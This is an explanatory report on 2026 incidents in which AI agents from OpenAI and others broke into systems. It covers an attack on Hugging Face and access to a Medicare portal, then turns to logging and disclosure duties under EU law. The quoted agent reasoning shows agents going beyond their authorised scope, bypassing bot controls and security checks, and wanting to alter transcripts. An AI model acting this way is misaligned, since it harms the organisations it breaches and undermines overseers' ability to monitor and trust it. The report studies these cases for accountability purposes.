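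A researcher can test faithfulness by changing one part of the model's input and checking whether the action and the stated reason change with it. Suppose the airline's agent cancels a ticket and writes that the insurance covers the customer's illness. The researcher runs the same conversation many times, with and without a message saying that a supervisor wants the case closed quickly. If the agent usually cancels only when the message is there, but never mentions it, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

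The corresponding test for the July attack would be to tell agents that nobody reads their transcripts and measure how many still attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

There is still good reason to treat the agents' text as informative, because much of it was incriminating. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Such statements are strong evidence that these agents had represented the limits of their task, because they would otherwise be hard to explain.

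The agents also did not seem to disguise their reasoning. At least 20 per cent expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but a search for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought itself found none. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to produce it and still misbehave. However, the search could not detect motives that an agent never wrote down.

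In some cases, what an agent wrote matches its later actions and other agents' records. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. A second agent reasoned that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and posted a veto. The first agent then wrote that it must not send the email, and seems not to have sent it. The stated reason, the message and the outcome are consistent across two transcripts, which is much better evidence than a single sentence.

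Other cases are ambiguous. An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment that would help the others. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it then wrote that its own chances were already poor: "Sacrifice rational." The agent may have decided based on that calculation, or it may have given in to the pressure and then written a justification. The transcript alone doesn't show which.

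The text can also be unclear. One agent wrote that it should perhaps keep a method to itself "to avoid swarm and service patch". The investigators thought it might have wanted to stop people from learning about the method and fixing the fault, but they could not be sure. Such passages matter for judging whether agents tried to conceal their actions. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. Because a language model selected and summarised the passages, they could not rule out stronger cases.

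Detecting an attack requires less information than explaining it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which examines chains of thought and tool calls, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment after studying the incident, and the assessment does not show how often the system would raise false alarms or miss an agent that wrote less openly about its actions.

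OpenAI also found in preliminary tests that the instructions and software from its products reduced agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is causal evidence that the agents' setting affects their behaviour, but it does not identify which of their stated reasons influenced it.

A transcript can thus support conclusions about what information an agent had, which options it considered and what purpose it stated before it acted. The conclusion about purpose is stronger if the agent accepted some disadvantage to pursue it, or if other records show the same plan. But a transcript records only one course of events, so it cannot show whether the agent would have acted the same way without that purpose. The records show that most of the sampled July agents wrote about the scorer when they joined the attack, and that their earlier behaviour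 fits this interest, but they do not establish that the interest caused the attack.

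## Duties to keep and disclose records: the Medicare portal case and European law

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its own records and found an earlier case in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had a record of the run, but nobody there noticed the access until August, and the Australian government heard about it only in September. A record helps the people affected only if it is kept until someone reads it and tells them what happened. European Union law regulates some of these steps, and Australia is now preparing its own rules.

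### Who looked at the records, and when

In November, the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises these documents.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent opens the files (still 18 June in the United States) |
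| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
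| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions in parliament |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog article that draws on the Guardian's reporting, puts the delay from the breach to the email at 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

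OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It also said that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. These are OpenAI's statements about its own record. The company offered the agency supporting evidence, but by 25 September neither side had released the agent's activity logs (Martin, 2026, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*).

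The government has published even less about the portal's logs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked some of the agent's requests. If the portal recorded these refusals, nobody acted on them. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed the breach. The government has not released the findings.

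Earlier audits had found weaknesses at Services Australia. In 2024, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the ANAO's summary. These findings do not explain why staff missed this breach.

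### Evidence from outside the two organisations

Transluce, an independent research lab, found traces of related agent activity in the public records of an outside web service the agents had used. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), these records show agents probing three other websites in May and June, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Transluce linked two of these cases, including the Australian one, to a group of agents OpenAI had confirmed as its own.

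Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had described the agents' contacts with the institute and two state bodies as "entirely normal" because they involved only public information. Transluce agrees that the agents obtained only a public file from the institute, but found that they bypassed the site's controls against bots to fetch it. If both accounts concern the same visits, the two sides may have looked at different evidence. A list of the files an agent obtained can look ordinary even when the full list of its requests does not. Transluce also warns that its records are incomplete, because the agents could have used the same service privately.

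There was also a dispute over whether the agent had broken into the Medicare portal at all. Martin reports that archived copies of the site suggest the agent may not have needed a workaround. The documents released in November weaken this doubt because they show that the agency's own testers helped confirm a vulnerability. But outsiders would need the activity logs to compare each of the agent's requests with what the site allowed.

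### The Australian response

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies but withheld the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, this creates no new duty and sets no start date.

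The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a proposed regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that faced the same penalty whether or not it reported would have little reason to search its old logs.

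### Delays in other incidents

Other developers also took months to find or disclose what their agents had done. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing and that Google's Gemini broke into several systems. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

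| Incident | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Breach | Email to the agency | 83 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Earliest tests, in April | Public disclosure | 3 to 4 months |
| Google | Incident in May | Public confirmation | About 4 months |
| OpenAI, New South Wales government | Later breach | Notice to the state government | Within 48 hours |

The intervals are not directly comparable because a company may tell an affected organisation about a breach privately before disclosing it publicly. Only the first interval can be divided into the time before discovery and the time from discovery to notification. About two thirds of it passed before anyone at OpenAI discovered the breach.

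The New South Wales case suggests how much live monitoring can speed up notice. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. He credited this with the quick notice. But OpenAI had also decided by then to notify affected parties before it fully understood an incident, so monitoring does not account for the whole improvement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contained an incident in one of its own tests within an hour. Containing an incident is different from giving notice of it, but it also requires a person or program to watch while the agent acts.

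### How long a log has to last

Searching old records is slow and expensive. In October, OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 graphics processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

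Such a search is possible only if the records still exist. An organisation that an agent has broken into needs its own log to check the developer's account, and that log has to survive until the organisation knows to preserve it. The retention period R therefore has to satisfy

R ≥ d + n + c

where d is the time until the developer discovers the act, n the time until it gives notice, and c the time the recipient takes to recognise the incident and stop the deletion of old logs. For the Medicare portal, d was up to 54 days and n at least 29. If the agency preserved its logs when it confirmed the vulnerability, c was 5 days, so R had to be at least 88 days. With a limit of 60 days, the portal's log would have disappeared in mid-August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. A limit of 90 days would have left two days to spare.

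OpenAI's own record only had to last until the company looked at it, but a 30-day limit would have deleted it before then too. Companies have reasons to set such limits, because storage costs money and logs often contain personal data, which European data protection law does not allow them to keep longer than they need.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes logging duties for high-risk AI systems. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while the deployer uses it professionally. When a hospital buys a medication agent, the hospital is the deployer and the company that sells the agent is the provider.

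- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and major changes to the system, to monitor the system after its release, and to supervise its use.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
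- Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for logs under their control, and also requires them to monitor how the system operates.

The legal minimum of six months for keeping records would have been long enough for the Medicare portal case, but not for OpenAI's later search. By the time OpenAI testified on 6 October, a company that kept only the minimum would have had no records from before early April. Transluce's earliest clear case of similar agent activity dates from 6 March.

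The Act also does not specify how often anyone must read the logs, whether weekly or yearly. Article 72 does require providers to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance actively and systematically, so a provider that never looked at that data would break the law.

### Which agents count as high-risk

An agent's legal category depends on its purpose, not on how independently it acts. One group of high-risk systems covers products, or safety components of products, that need outside certification under certain EU safety laws. A hospital's medication agent would probably belong to this group, because software that guides treatment usually counts as a medical device. The other group covers systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and prioritising emergency calls. A system in this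 second group does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

The airline's cancellation agent is not on the list, although some of its actions are irreversible. A general research agent such as the one that opened the Medicare files is not on it either. A deployer that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

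These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for certified products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for certified products. One reason was that the technical standards were late.

The relevant international standard for logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft when standards bodies circulated it for comment in 2025. Even when a European standard is finished, providers that follow it can presume they meet the Act's requirement only after the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, each provider has to work out for itself which events Article 12 covers.

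### Whether the required log could answer an auditor

The five questions that Nian and colleagues ask of an audit trail can also be put to the Act.

| Question | What the Act requires | What a log might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Events relevant to risks, monitoring and supervision | The arguments and result of each tool call |
| In what context? | Technical documentation, which the provider keeps for ten years | The conversation, and attempts that a monitor blocked |
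| Was it permitted? | Instructions for use and human oversight | The version of the rules in force, and any approval |
| Who was responsible? | Duties for the provider and the deployer | The person or agent that requested a particular action |
| Is the record intact? | Protection of the system against outside attackers | A way to detect changes by the operator |

Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use these fields to answer some questions about a wrong match. Article 12 has no comparable list for agents that call tools.

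Suppose a company's agent screens job applicants, and the company requires a recruiter to confirm every rejection. The log contains "application 417, rejected, 15:02" but nothing about the recruiter, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule. A strict authority could argue that the log fails Article 12 because supervising the agent requires evidence of the confirmation. The provider could reply that the Act requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that the company can record confirmations elsewhere. A technical standard could settle this by listing the fields a log must contain.

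The Act is weakest in protecting the integrity of the log. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. But Article 12 does not require a hash chain, or require that an independent party hold a copy of the latest hash, so a company could meet its literal terms with a log that its own staff can edit unnoticed.

Authorities can demand access to the logs under Article 21. A rejected applicant has a narrower right under Article 86, which entitles people to have the deployer explain the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. That article does not give the applicant a right to check the explanation against the log.

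### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
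|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete first report and add the rest later. This addresses the reason Kwon gave for OpenAI's delay. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that discovers a dangerous fault may therefore need to save the faulty version before installing a repair.

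If the 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. The 54 days before OpenAI became aware of the breach would not have counted, because the limit runs from awareness. Such a deadline shortens the time between discovery and notice, but it does little to make companies read their logs. It could even make them less eager to do so unless the duty to monitor is enforced.

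Article 73 would probably not have covered the breach even if it had happened in Europe. The agent was not a high-risk system, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a system or model reaches the market, although this exclusion does not cover tests under real-world conditions.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how this applies to a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did here.

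### Evidence in court under the Product Liability Directive

The new EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

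Suppose the hospital's medication agent orders 4,000 mg of a painkiller per day for a patient who weighs 40 kg, and the patient suffers liver damage. Normally the patient would have to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The evidence about the defect is mostly in the manufacturer's hands. The directive deals with this in several steps:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the order and the blood tests.
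2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the trace and the dose rules. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court also presumes the causal link.

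The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. The court can also require evidence in an accessible form, which matters because an agent's trace may run to thousands of lines. Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the court must presume a defect or a causal link when the patient has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

Deleted logs are a harder case because the manufacturer can no longer disclose them. The patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. The manufacturer's liability usually lasts for ten years after the product reached the market, so a log that a company deletes after six months may be gone long before a claim. How a court treats the deletion will depend partly on national rules of evidence.

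The defendant is in a worse position if its product cannot record events at all. The directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and its recitals give the lack of legally required logging functions as an example. The AI Act's logging requirement applies to the medication agent only from August 2028, so before then the patient would need to point to another legal requirement.

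Many losses that agents cause fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If the airline's agent wrongly cancelled a customer's economy ticket, the customer could not claim under the directive. An agency such as Services Australia could not claim either, because only natural persons can.

### Legal responsibility and technical causation

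A court can hold a manufacturer liable even if nobody knows what went wrong technically. In the hospital case, the model may have misread the patient's weight, the dose rule may have left weight out, or the order may have bypassed the monitor. If the manufacturer withholds the trace, the presumption of a defect applies whichever of these happened. The presumption puts the risk of missing evidence on the party that controls the evidence, which gives that party a reason to keep and produce it. But it doesn't identify the technical failure, so an engineer who relied on the judgment to find the fault might repair the wrong component.

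Disclosure can also reveal that someone else partly caused the harm. Suppose the trace shows that the agent used an outdated weight of 55 kg from the hospital's records. That is good evidence of how the overdose happened, but it does not necessarily free the manufacturer from liability, because a court might decide that a safe product should have required a recent weight. If both the defect and the hospital's error contributed, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient but may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

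In Australia, the technical cause was clearer than the legal responsibility. OpenAI accepted that its agent had opened the files, but the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Head Topics says the access broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that the access was lawful.

Many criminal offences are hard to apply to an agent because they depend on what a person knew or intended, and the agent is not a legal person. The rapid review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. To decide such a case, a court would need to know which warnings staff had received, which safeguards they had considered and when they had acted, but not why the model kept trying after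 the portal refused its requests. An agent's trace contains little about what staff knew or did. The emails and text messages that the government released in November mainly concern the official response after OpenAI's notice, so a court would also need the company's internal records.
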